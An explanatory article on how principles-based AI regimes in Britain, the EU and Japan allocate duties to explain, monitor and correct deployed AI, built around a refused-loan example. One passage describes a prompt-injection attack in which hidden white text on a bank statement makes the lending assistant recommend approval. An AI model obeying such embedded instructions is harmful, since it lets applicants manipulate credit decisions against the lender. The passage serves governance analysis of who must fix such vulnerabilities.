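# Developer accountability for deployed AI under principles-based regimes: the duties to explain, monitor, correct and stop

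## What a principles-based regime is and whom it addresses

Developer accountability for deployed AI is the part of AI governance that covers what happens after a developer (an organisation that trains or materially modifies an AI model or system) releases its product and other organisations start to use it. Accountability means that when the product gets something wrong, the developer must explain its conduct to someone entitled to question it, judge it and attach consequences. Some legislatures have tried to specify in detail what that involves. Other governments, including Britain's, run principles-based regimes, in which they state the outcome they want in general terms and leave regulators and firms to work out what conduct meets it.

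### Principles and rules

"Drive safely" is a principle, while "do not exceed 50 km/h" is a rule. Anyone with a radar gun can check compliance with the rule, and drivers know in advance what it requires. But the rule permits 50 on ice outside a school, which is reckless, and forbids 55 on an empty straight road at noon, which is harmless. The principle covers the icy road, but someone, typically a judge after a crash, has to decide what safe driving meant there that night, and a careful driver may have guessed differently.

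Most regimes for AI, like most traffic codes, contain both specific rules and general principles, so calling a regime principles-based means that it relies more on principles. The argument for this approach is that nobody drafting a rule today knows what next year's systems will do. The argument against it is that a firm that doesn't want to spend the money can interpret a word like "appropriate" very loosely until a regulator or court with enough expertise reviews that interpretation. How well the regime works therefore depends heavily on who interprets the principles and what powers they have.

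In Britain, existing regulators interpret and apply the principles, each within its own field. A March 2023 white paper set out five principles, which the UK government's *Implementing the UK's AI regulatory principles* (2024) repeats: safety, security and robustness; appropriate transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress, meaning the ability to challenge an AI-assisted outcome and get a remedy. No AI statute backs them. Computer Weekly counted at least 13 regulators with some remit over AI, none of them dedicated to it.

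The principles address regulators directly and firms only indirectly. Government guidance describes the principles as voluntary, leaves their use to each regulator's discretion and says they do not supersede existing law. A regulator satisfied that its rules already cover AI can continue as before. The white paper anticipated a later statutory duty on regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, as EU Law Analysis (2023) noted, but Parliament has not enacted one. In *AI Legislative Guide*, the lawyer Callum Sinclair finds no AI-specific legislation in the UK beyond a requirement for government reports on copyright. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), the government has no timetable for a dedicated law.

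### Three degrees of legal force

The same sentence about fairness can be a suggestion or an enforceable duty, depending on where it sits.

Voluntary guidance has the least force. In May 2025 Ofgem, the British energy regulator, published guidance on the ethical use of AI for the companies it licenses. The law firm Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK* lists its contents as governance measures, an approach to identifying and managing risks, and the competences a company needs. Ofgem considers the existing regulatory framework adequate and offers the guidance to complement it. A supplier that ignores the advice on competences therefore breaches no new duty, though it may find the omission hard to defend if its AI later causes it to breach its licence.

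Principles carry more weight when a regulator applies them through law it already enforces. The clearest current example is the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms. In September 2025 it reconfirmed that it is a "technology-agnostic, principles-based and outcomes-focused regulator" and would write no new rules specific to AI. Its existing rules still apply, including the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, under which named individuals answer for particular parts of a firm's business. Bird & Bird report that the FCA stresses this accountability especially where a third party supplies the AI, so a bank cannot simply blame its vendor. The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, has described the regulator's concern as "egregious failures that are not dealt with", a standard that depends as much on what a firm does after a failure as on the failure itself.

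A legislature can also put an open-ended standard directly into statute. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU AI Act, bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. It is a plain rule for systems intended to produce such material, but works much more like a principle for general image generators. The developer of a general image generator breaks the law if such output is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer has no "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it and to correct observed or reported misuse.

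The regulation's preamble gives examples of safeguards, such as cleaning the training data, filtering outputs and detecting abuse, but it sets no numerical threshold. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. Because the state of the art advances, a filter that is adequate in December 2026 may be inadequate a year later, even if the law has not changed. Compliance requires judgement, as it does with Ofgem's guidance, and under the regulation a wrong judgement can bring penalties.

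Most provisions are not binding, at least for general-purpose AI (models that can perform many different tasks). *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined provisions in twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22 percent were in binding law. Four in five of the responsible bodies have mandates that predate general-purpose AI, so Britain's reliance on existing regulators is common. A count of provisions is a rough measure, because one clause in a statute can matter more than ten in a strategy document. The study also covers only risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting, not everything a developer might owe.

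### The contrast with the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 relies more on rules than on principles. It sorts AI systems into classes, bans some practices outright and attaches duties to the rest according to class. A developer can mostly look up whether a system that assesses people's credit is "high-risk" under the Act, whereas whether the system is "fair" is open to argument. The National Law Review names credit assessment among the uses in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive applications, along with employment, education and law enforcement.

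The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The amending regulation moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028. Other parts of the Act already apply. According to the European Commission, the duties on developers of general-purpose models apply from August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026.

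In the preamble to the regulation, the European Union gives two main reasons for the delay. The technical standards that would show developers how to comply were late, and so were the national arrangements for supervising and assessing systems. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are fairly general in places, and the standards are supposed to turn them into something a firm can check. A rule-based law cannot operate until somebody has done that work. Britain's approach postpones much of it until a regulator or a court has a case to decide, so the regime can start sooner, but firms are unsure for longer about what it requires.

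### The parties to a refused loan

Suppose a developer trains a large language model and sells access to it. A software firm uses the model to build an assistant for lenders. The assistant reads a loan application and the bank statements that come with it, summarises them and recommends a decision. A lender buys the assistant, and one of its loan officers reads a recommendation to refuse an applicant, agrees with it and sends the refusal letter.

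| Role | In the lending case | What this party can see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Developer: trains or materially modifies the model or system | The company that trained the language model | The model's training, safety measures and versions, but seldom the individual loan decisions |
| Integrator: builds the developer's model into a product or service | The software firm | The assistant's instructions, data connections and screens, but not the training of the model underneath |
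| Deployer: uses the AI system in its own work | The lender | Which applications go through the assistant, and how much weight staff give it |
| User: operates or talks to the system | The loan officer | The recommendation, and the choice to disagree with it |
| Affected person: someone the output bears on | The applicant | The refusal letter, and possibly nothing else |

The applicant may not even know that an AI system was involved. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the British Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, notes that people are often unaware of AI uses that affect them and their rights.

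Official vocabularies divide this chain differently. In the UK government's guidance, a developer is anyone who designs, builds, trains, adapts or combines AI models and applications, which includes the software firm. A deployer is anyone who uses or supplies an AI application to serve end users, which probably includes the software firm too. The guidance's list of key terms has no separate entry for a person in the applicant's position. EU law mostly calls the developer the "provider", while Japan's guidelines use "AI provider" for the integrator and "AI business user" for the deployer, so a statement about providers' duties can refer to different companies in the EU and Japan.

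Firms also misclassify their own roles. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, audited suppliers of AI recruitment tools. According to Bird & Bird, several had wrongly defined themselves as processors, which handle personal data on a customer's instructions, when they were controllers, which decide why and how to use the data. This label, combined with vague contracts, let them avoid compliance responsibilities. What a firm does with the system and the data is better evidence of its role than the label it chooses.

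A regulator's legal reach depends on a company's role. The FCA supervises the lender, but normally not the software firm or the developer. The UK government accepts in its guidance that a regulator's power to hold developers and deployers legally to account depends on whether they fall within its remit. Data protection law reaches further along the chain because it applies to whoever handles the personal data, and the Information Commissioner's Office has planned to seek assurances from model developers about the personal information they train on. But the lending case fits the general pattern. Schwab and colleagues found that duties fall mainly on deployers, purchasers, platforms and supervised firms, and that no jurisdiction in their sample outside the EU imposes a binding duty on a model developer to evaluate its model.

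That is an odd fit with the technology. Training fixes a model's capabilities, and every product built on the model inherits them. If the model tends to misread the irregular income of self-employed people as a sign of financial trouble, the software firm can try to work around the fault and the lender can tell its staff to watch for it, but neither can retrain the model.

### Why testing before release is not enough

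The British safety principle applies "throughout the AI life cycle", which the UK government defines to include operation, maintenance and use, through to decommissioning. A developer that tested its system carefully but did not monitor it after release would not meet the principle.

Suppose the software firm tested the assistant on two years of past applications and found it accurate. Interest rates then rise, and the lender starts advertising to freelancers, whose bank statements look nothing like those in the test. The assistant becomes less accurate even though nobody has changed the software. This is usually called drift, which means a change in a system's performance because its inputs, its setting or the system itself has changed since testing.

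Loan officers also find their own uses for the assistant. They ask it to draft refusal letters and, after a while, to supply the reasons for refusal, though nobody tested it for either task. With a general-purpose model, the problem starts with the developer, who cannot test every product that customers will build. Those customers cannot see the whole model either. Schwab and colleagues point out that a model's dangerous capabilities are not visible from any single application.

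Meanwhile, the developer replaces the model with a newer version, the software firm rewrites the assistant's instructions, and the lender adjusts the point at which a recommendation triggers a refusal. Each change may be an improvement by itself, but the combination may go untested. Medical device regulators have started to plan for this. Britain's MHRA is preparing guidance on predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer sets out in advance how it will manage updates to a product already on the market.

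A test would miss some faults even if nothing changed. If the assistant badly misreads one application in 50,000, a test on 2,000 applications has about a 96 percent chance of missing the fault. Lenders that together process a million applications a year would encounter it about twenty times a year.

A developer's duties after release are to explain the system, monitor how it behaves in use, take in feedback and complaints, report incidents, correct and update the system, and make sure people can oversee and stop it. An incident is an event in which the system causes harm or comes close enough to need investigation.

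## Accountability, and how a principle becomes a duty

An organisation owes each of these duties to somebody, and it matters who that is and what they can do with the organisation's answer. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and the forum it answers to. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question it and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

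A forum can be a court, a regulator, an auditor or a professional body. Suppose the lender's refusals of self-employed applicants double in the spring and the FCA asks why. The lender produces its records, which show that a new version of the assistant went live in March. The FCA asks who approved it and what they tested, concludes that the lender should have noticed the change by April, and tells it to reconsider the refused applications. This exchange contains every part of Bovens's definition, but most of them would be missing if the FCA could only read a report that the lender chose to publish.

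The word "may" in the definition means that consequences must be possible but need not follow every time. A lender with a good explanation might lose only staff time. Consequences can also be informal, such as bad publicity.

### Cause, liability and transparency

Causal responsibility concerns what produced an outcome. The model's training, the software firm's instructions and the loan officer's agreement all contributed to the refusal letter. Tracing those causes helps an engineer find the fault, but it doesn't settle who has to answer for the refusal. The lender may have to answer for a refusal that stems entirely from the model, while the developer that caused the fault may not have to answer to anyone.

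Liability is a legal obligation to pay compensation or accept a penalty. A firm can settle a claim without explaining anything, which is liability with very little accountability. Another firm might spend weeks answering a regulator's questions about a fault that harmed nobody, and pay nothing.

A firm can be transparent without being accountable, though the two are easy to confuse because both involve giving out information. Suppose the developer publishes a document about its model that discloses a known difficulty with irregular incomes. The software firm publishes accuracy figures, and the lender tells every applicant that it uses AI. A freelancer whom the lender has refused reads all of this, works out that the known fault probably explains the refusal, and writes to the lender. She gets a standard reply. If no law gives her a right to more and no regulator takes an interest, the matter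 ends there. All three firms have been transparent, but none has been accountable for the refusal, because nobody could make them answer her or change the decision.

Much financial supervision is confidential, so a lender can be thoroughly accountable to its regulator while the public learns almost nothing.

### Having to prove compliance

A government can put the word "accountability" on a list of principles without obliging anyone to do anything. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which Britain largely kept after leaving the EU, shows one way to give the word legal force. Article 5(1) lists principles for handling personal data, including fairness, accuracy and using no more data than the purpose needs. Article 5(2) makes the controller, such as the lender, responsible for complying with them and requires it to "be able to demonstrate" that it complies.

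That last requirement has most of the practical effect. If the data protection authority asks whether the lender uses bank statements fairly, the lender cannot reply that nobody has shown otherwise. It needs evidence, which in practice means having kept records all along. A lender that treated every applicant fairly but could not show it would still be in breach.

The EU's Court of Justice applied this reasoning in December 2023, in a case brought after hackers stole data on millions of people from Bulgaria's tax agency. The court held that when a victim claims compensation, the agency has to prove that its security measures were appropriate, but that the theft alone did not prove them inadequate.

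"Fairness" in the GDPR is about as vague as fairness in the UK's five AI principles. The GDPR's version works as a duty because the law identifies who must hold the evidence and lets an authority demand it and impose fines. For AI, the weak point is who counts as a "controller". A developer is normally the controller of personal data it trains on, but usually not of the bank statements in a loan application. The lender must demonstrate fairness while relying on a model it cannot inspect, and must use contracts to get the developer's help.

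### Japan's guidelines, from principle to task

Japan's government has spelled out many of the steps between a principle and a task. *AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2*, which the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) published jointly with the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) on 31 March 2026, contains ten common principles for every business that develops, supplies or uses AI. It then gives separate lists of tasks for developers, integrators and deployers.

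None of this is binding. The ministries argue that legislation lags behind the technology and that detailed rules might inhibit innovation, so they rely on voluntary effort. They say a business may lose commercial opportunities if society considers its efforts insufficient. Japan's AI Act of 2025 adds little pressure. According to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a newsletter on Japan's AI legislation, the Act has 28 articles and no penalties, and only Article 7 in substance addresses companies. The law firm still considers it a mistake to conclude that companies need do nothing, because the guidelines supply the working standards that the Act leaves out. It also notes that the cabinet committed in July 2026 to continual review of the whole system, so the voluntary approach may not last.

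The table follows safety, transparency and accountability from the common principle to the main tasks for each kind of business.

| Principle | All businesses | Developer | Integrator | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Avoid harm; keep AI controllable, with periodic monitoring; plan responses to danger | Use suitable training data; set requirements for expected and unexpected conditions; give guidance on safe use | Keep to the developer's intended scope; check how real conditions differ from those the developer expected; periodically verify that use is proper | Follow the integrator's instructions; confirm that the system works to specification |
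| Transparency | Keep logs; inform stakeholders as far as is reasonable and technically possible | Keep records for later checks; give information on failures, fixes and updates | Document the system; give information on failures, incidents and updates | Inform those concerned when AI output feeds a business decision |
| Accountability | Keep decisions traceable; appoint a responsible person; settle who is responsible for what | Explain to integrators that quality may change in use; document development | Tell deployers how to use the system properly; draw up service terms | Run a help desk; explain evaluations to the people evaluated, if they ask |

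In the safety row, the principle includes monitoring for everyone, but the developer's tasks all concern work before release. Checking actual use is listed under the integrator and the deployer.

In the accountability row, the two ministries keep accountability separate from disclosure, as Bovens does. They define accountability as "taking actual and legal responsibilities for AI" and creating the conditions for doing so. They ask businesses to name a responsible person, to accept comments on incorrect output where necessary, and to divide responsibilities through contracts or public commitments. They depart from Bovens by not creating a forum. "Stakeholders" receive explanations, but none of them has the power to judge an explanation inadequate and act on it. The loan applicant comes closest, since the lender should explain itself if she asks, but the guidelines give her no further step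 if the explanation is poor.

Under the heading "After developing AI", the ministries list five matters for developers:

- keep up with new methods of attacking AI systems and identify what each step of development should take into account;
- give timely information about the system, including its intended scope, its operating status, the causes of failures, what the developer is doing about them, and the reasons for updates;
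- explain to integrators that performance may change significantly once people start using the system;
- document the development process, the data and the algorithms, as far as possible in a form that third parties can check, though without having to disclose every document;
- contribute to innovation.

All the items except the first and last are about informing and documenting. The integrator's list for the same period also has many items about informing, but it includes dealing with vulnerabilities and responding to privacy violations.

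Suppose somebody discovers that white text hidden on the white background of a bank statement makes the assistant recommend approval. The guidelines make the software firm responsible for dealing with this vulnerability. The firm can strip hidden text from documents before the model reads them, but it cannot make the model less likely to follow instructions in a bank statement, because that depends on training. The developer should take account of the new attack and inform its customers, but none of the five items plainly requires it to fix the model.

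The English version of the guidelines demands less of integrators than the ministries' *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Ver1.2”* (2026). The guidelines say integrators should "discuss to deal with vulnerabilities", while the outline says they should "make efforts to eliminate vulnerabilities". On privacy violations, the guidelines have integrators discuss a protection strategy, while the outline expects them to handle violations properly and prevent a recurrence. Both documents are provisional translations, so the difference may come from the translator.

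Other passages give more of the work back to the developer. The 2026 version defines developers as responsible, even after deployment, for maintaining and improving a model's performance through post-training (further adjustment after its initial training). The law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026) describes this as an expansion of the definition and notes that a company which fine-tunes a model and supplies the result is both developer and integrator, so both lists apply to the software firm if it adjusts the model on old loan files. One item listed under development, on keeping records for later verification, also covers measures developers should take to maintain and improve quality, because performance may deteriorate in use.

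The ministries encourage developers of the most advanced systems to consult the code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023 through the Hiroshima AI Process. Under the code, developers should monitor deployed systems for vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse, and take appropriate action. By March 2026, 25 organisations, nine of them Japanese, had submitted reports under the code's voluntary reporting scheme. The code would probably cover the developer of the large language model in the lending example, but not a small company that trains a conventional credit-scoring model, which would have little guidance beyond the shorter list.

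The ministries' *Outline of “AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.2”* (2026) describes a long appendix that gives firms supplementary points, specific methods and references for carrying out each task. A checklist helps a firm see which tasks it has covered, and a worksheet helps it decide how to do the rest. The firm is supposed to choose who is responsible before filling in the worksheet, and to enter a review date. On contracts, the appendix covers how to distribute risk along a complicated supply chain and how to present objective evidence after an accident.

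For the software firm, "periodically verify whether the AI system or service is used for proper purposes" could thus become a named employee reviewing a sample of the assistant's uses every quarter. That is specific enough to check, but the firm itself decides whether a quarterly sample is enough. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *AI Guidelines for Business Appendix Ver1.1* (2025), the previous edition, describes the appendix as a set of examples that businesses need not implement in full. In the same edition, who operates the system depends on how it is supplied. The lender runs the assistant if it buys it outright, but the software firm runs it if the lender subscribes to it as a service.

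### The case for principles, premise by premise

The Japanese ministries give only brief reasons for avoiding detailed rules. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, make a fuller case, but only for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced ones available. They want governments to make high-level safety principles mandatory and add some rules where these are already feasible. They also recommend that regulators and third parties closely monitor developers' compliance, and that regulators urgently build up their capacity. They think the regime should probably become more rule-based over time.

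They state seven assumptions behind this advice and concede that anyone who disputes them might prefer more rules. Two of the assumptions are that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that many safety practices are immature. A detailed rule written under those conditions may lock in the wrong practice. This is a good argument against detailed rules on how to test a model for dangerous abilities, but a much weaker one against detailed rules on incident reports, since a regulator can set a reporting deadline without mature science.

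Two more claims are that developers are best placed to invent better safety practices and that their incentives do not match the public interest. The first is plausible for anything that depends on training, but less so for harm that shows up far from the developer, as in the lender's files. The second is the reason for making the principles mandatory. Together they imply that the people who know most about making the system safe also have a commercial reason to do less than they could.

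Schuett and colleagues assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, but are better placed to judge whether a company's practices are adequate than to write detailed rules. Their case depends heavily on this last assumption. It has some support from everyday experience, since a food inspector who couldn't design a restaurant kitchen can still see that one is dirty. But the inspector can enter the kitchen, while a regulator judging a developer's monitoring mostly sees records that the developer created and selected, and Schuett and colleagues themselves say that developers have poor incentives. They therefore call for close oversight by regulators and outside parties, and for more regulatory capacity. Without these, their argument does not support relying on principles. Japan's guidelines do not even require developers to follow the principles.

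The seventh assumption, that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty, seems fair because they have legal departments. But the software firm may have forty employees and no lawyer, and the Japanese allocation makes it responsible for vulnerabilities and privacy violations. For such a firm, a short list of rules might be cheaper and safer than having to work out what "appropriate" means.

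Older legal theory helps explain which duties suit rules and which suit principles. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and lawyer Louis Kaplow distinguished the two forms by when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this in advance for a rule, while a court or regulator does it after the event for a standard (his term for something like a principle), leaving everyone subject to the standard to guess in the meantime. Rules therefore take more work to write and standards take more work to apply, so the case for a rule is stronger when a duty will arise often.

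To take invented figures, suppose a rule costs £2 million more to prepare than a principle but saves £500 in advice and argument each time somebody has to apply it. The rule recovers its extra cost after 4,000 uses, so if technology makes it obsolete after two years, it needs 2,000 uses a year. Lenders refuse applicants every day in broadly similar circumstances, which favours a rule about what a refusal notice must contain. A principle is better suited to new kinds of behaviour by a frontier model, because such cases are rare and each one differs.

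Julia Black, a legal scholar at the London School of Economics, was sympathetic to principles-based regulation, but her *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008) describes several ways it can undermine itself. Principles are meant to give firms flexibility, yet nervous firms may copy each other or treat informal guidance as a rule. Japan's optional checklist could easily have that effect. Principles also need enforcement to be credible, but if a regulator punishes every reasonable misreading, firms will demand rules. Principles can build trust between firms and regulators, but they work only where some trust already exists.

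### The comparison with medicine

By 2019, at least 84 initiatives had published ethical principles for AI, many of them resembling the principles of medical ethics. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), the Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued that this resemblance is misleading because medicine has many supports for its principles that AI development lacks.

Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe patients duties of loyalty. Over a long history, their profession has developed norms of good conduct and tested ways to turn principles into bedside decisions, with help from ethics committees and professional guidance. A doctor who ignores these duties and norms can lose their licence or face a malpractice claim. An AI developer has customers and shareholders, but the applicant in the lending example is neither, and no professional body can strike off an engineer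 who didn't care whether the model interpreted her income correctly.

One reply is that Mittelstadt was mainly criticising voluntary ethics, and that by using the word "alone" in his title he concedes that principles might work with something added. Article 5(2) of the GDPR adds an authority that can demand evidence and impose fines, which partly supplies the sanctions he found missing. Schuett and colleagues assume poor incentives and propose mandatory principles and outside scrutiny. Neither approach depends on developers caring about loan applicants as doctors are expected to care about patients.

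This reply is weaker on methods. A regulator can order a developer to be fair, but the order doesn't supply a proven way of making a language model treat irregular incomes correctly. Japan's appendix is a serious attempt to collect methods, and it is better than leaving every firm to start from nothing, but collecting methods doesn't show that they work. Mittelstadt's objection therefore still largely holds against Japan's guidelines, which lack sanctions and much of the proof that their methods work. The objection is weaker against data protection law.

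### British finance before and after 2008

Finance is a closer precedent than medicine, because Britain tried principles there on firms that had strong commercial incentives and a regulator watching them. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), the FCA's predecessor, had eleven Principles for Businesses. One required firms to pay due regard to customers' interests and treat them fairly. In April 2007 the FSA published a paper promoting greater reliance on principles and outcomes. That September, customers queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that depended heavily on short-term borrowing from financial markets.

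The FSA's internal audit, published in March 2008, found that its supervisors had not pressed the bank's management hard enough about how vulnerable its business model was to changing market conditions. A year later the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, acknowledged the limits of a purely principles-based regime, saying that such an approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles".

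The episode is weaker evidence against principles than his line suggests. American regulators relied more on detailed rules and had a financial crisis too. Banks' capital requirements, which failed badly in both countries, were already full of detailed rules and formulas. The audit criticised the FSA's supervision, because the FSA had the authority to ask difficult questions and did not ask enough of them. That fits the advice from Schuett and colleagues about close oversight, but it is also discouraging. The FSA was a dedicated regulator with more than 2,000 staff and long experience with banks, which is more than any British regulator can yet bring to AI.

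Britain continued to regulate by principles afterwards, but the FSA supervised firms more intrusively. In 2013 the government replaced the FSA with the FCA and a separate regulator for the soundness of banks. The Senior Managers regime followed in 2016. In 2023 the FCA added a twelfth principle, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers, and supported it with more detailed rules and guidance. The FCA's decision to write no new AI rules relies on this whole mixture of principles, detailed rules and supervision.

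The strongest evidence that a British financial principle can work as a duty comes from payment protection insurance, which was supposed to cover borrowers' repayments if they fell ill or lost their jobs. Banks sold it widely to people who didn't need it or could never have claimed on it. When the FSA told firms to assess complaints against its principles as well as its detailed sales rules, the banks went to court, arguing that the principles could not add obligations where specific rules already covered the sale. The High Court rejected that argument in 2011, and firms eventually paid about £38 billion to customers, many of whom had bought their policies years before the judgment.

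## The duty to explain

A freelancer who wants to challenge a refused loan has only the refusal letter, so she depends on what the lender tells her. Customers who complained about payment protection insurance could read the policy and see what it excluded. Britain's AI principles and Japan's guidelines both call for explanations, but neither government has settled what a sufficient explanation contains, partly because "explain" covers three duties, which different firms owe to different people.

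### Explaining a decision, a system or a failure

The lender owes the applicant an explanation of why it refused her, early enough for her to contest the decision and in language she can follow. Under the GDPR, a firm that makes automated decisions about people must tell them so when it obtains their data. It must also give anyone who asks "meaningful information about the logic involved".

The developer owes the software firm an explanation of the system, and the software firm owes one to the lender. Each explanation covers what the system is for, where it fails and what has changed since the last version. Customers need it in writing before they start building and again before each change takes effect, with enough detail for an engineer to test the system against it. In March 2026, for example, SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, replaced its percentage scores with points. The lawyer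 Michael Huertas warns in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that an old score of 98.5 percent does not translate into 985 points. A lender that converted its old cut-off that way would refuse the wrong people, even if SCHUFA had calculated every score correctly.

After a failure, the firms owe an explanation to whoever is entitled to investigate it, such as a regulator, a court or a business customer. A firm can send an incident notification before anyone knows the cause, but the explanation comes later and reconstructs the failure, with evidence for each step. To answer the FCA's question about the spring refusals, the lender would have to establish what had changed in the March version and why nobody noticed.

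None of these can replace another. The release notes for the March version would not help the freelancer contest her refusal, and the FCA would not learn why refusals doubled from a letter to her, even a good one.

### The SCHUFA judgment and the firm behind the score

When several firms contribute to a refusal, each can send the applicant to another for an explanation. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with this problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which most lawyers call the SCHUFA judgment.

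A lender refused a loan to a German woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse rejected her complaint. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision.

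Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The court held that "decision" is broad enough to include a calculated probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. To establish its effects, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Producing a score is therefore a decision in itself when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

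The court also considered what would happen if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision. OQ could not demand the logic from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision. The bank might owe her the logic, but it generally would not have it. The judgment closes this gap by placing the duty on the firm that holds the information.

It also makes the scoring unlawful unless an exception applies. The decision must be necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law with suitable safeguards, or based on their explicit consent. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law authorised SCHUFA's scoring, and noted that court's serious doubts. OQ had complained more than five years before the ruling.

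The ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks used the score, as noted on the legal scholarship site Verfassungsblog (2023). In the lending example, the equivalent fact is how often loan officers depart from the assistant's recommendation. The CJEU set no percentage, but if officers follow nearly every recommendation to refuse, a court could treat the recommendation as the decision, even though the loan officer's name is on the letter.

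It is less certain whether the duty would then fall on the software firm. SCHUFA was a controller that scored people from its own files. A software firm that analyses statements only on the lender's instructions may be a processor, in which case the lender still has to answer the applicant. The judgment gives no direct basis for making the developer write to the freelancer, because the developer does not assess any particular borrower.

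### What the explanation must contain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled much of what a scorer has to explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in 2019. It had told CK only that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed to her suggested that her credit was very good.

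CK still received nothing more, so she asked a Vienna court to enforce the ruling. An expert the court appointed thought she should get the data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data produced the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to hand over the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

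The CJEU instead held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form, so that she could understand which of her personal data the agency had used and how. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because an ordinary person could not follow them. The agency had to explain the process even if it was complex. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

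The word "actually" meant that the agency had to explain any difference between the assessment sent to the phone operator and the one disclosed to CK. But the court did not give her the expert's means of checking that explanation. She could verify her own data, but for the rest she would depend heavily on an authority or court with the power to investigate.

The CJEU held that a firm that considers information a protected trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. It also held that the GDPR rules out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The duty to explain again fell on the firm that made the score, even though the phone operator had refused the contract.

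Authorities have since applied both judgments. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, an energy supplier in Austria confirmed a customer's online application and then rejected it within about a minute, using a score from the agency KSV1870. In September 2025 the Austrian authority found that both companies had breached their transparency duties. The authority accepted that the supplier needed automated screening to enter into contracts. But KSV1870 had no contract with the customer and no other exception applied, so the authority barred it from scoring him for such decisions without his consent. The same month, Hamburg's authority fined a financial company €492,000 for answering rejected credit card applicants with boilerplate.

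### Two letters to the freelancer

UK courts need not follow either CJEU judgment, because both came after Britain left the EU, though they may take them into account. The standard is still a useful one to apply to the British lender's refusal letter. This version would fail:

> We are unable to offer you a loan. We assess applications using advanced technology that considers many factors, including income, spending and existing commitments. Your application did not meet our criteria at this time.

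Every sentence might be true, but the freelancer cannot tell which factor mattered or whether the lender made a mistake. A Berlin bank gave this kind of answer to a credit card applicant with a high regular income and a good credit record. The bank described its scoring procedure in general terms and never addressed his case, according to *Bank fined for GDPR breach*, a page by the law firm MTR Legal. Berlin's data protection authority fined the bank €300,000, according to *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*, from the privacy association IAPP.

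More numbers would not necessarily help. *A three-Level Framework for LLM-Enhanced eXplainable AI* (2025) includes a sample conversation in which a borrower who was refused a loan learns that a credit score of 580 contributed −0.35 to the decision. The figure is specific, but the borrower does not know its scale or what credit score would have been enough.

A useful letter would read more like this:

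> We refused your application for £8,000 because we put your regular income at £1,450 a month, and we require £1,900 for a loan of this size. An AI system assessed your bank statements from April to September, and a loan officer agreed with its recommendation. The system left out two payments totalling £5,400, in June and August, because it classed them as one-off. Counting them would raise your average income to £2,350 a month. When we ran the assessment again with them included, the system recommended approval. If you earned this money from your work, please send us the invoices. A different member of staff will then review your application.

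The freelancer can now see the probable mistake and knows what to send, but the lender could not have written this letter from its own files.

| Fact needed | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| The £1,900 minimum and the reason for it | Lender |
| The bank statements and the loan officer's decision | Lender |
| How the assistant classed each payment | Lender if it runs the assistant itself; software firm if the lender subscribes |
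| The assistant's instructions and settings that day | Software firm |
| The exact version of the underlying model | Developer, and the software firm if it recorded the version |
| The result with the two payments included | Software firm, if the developer still offers that version |

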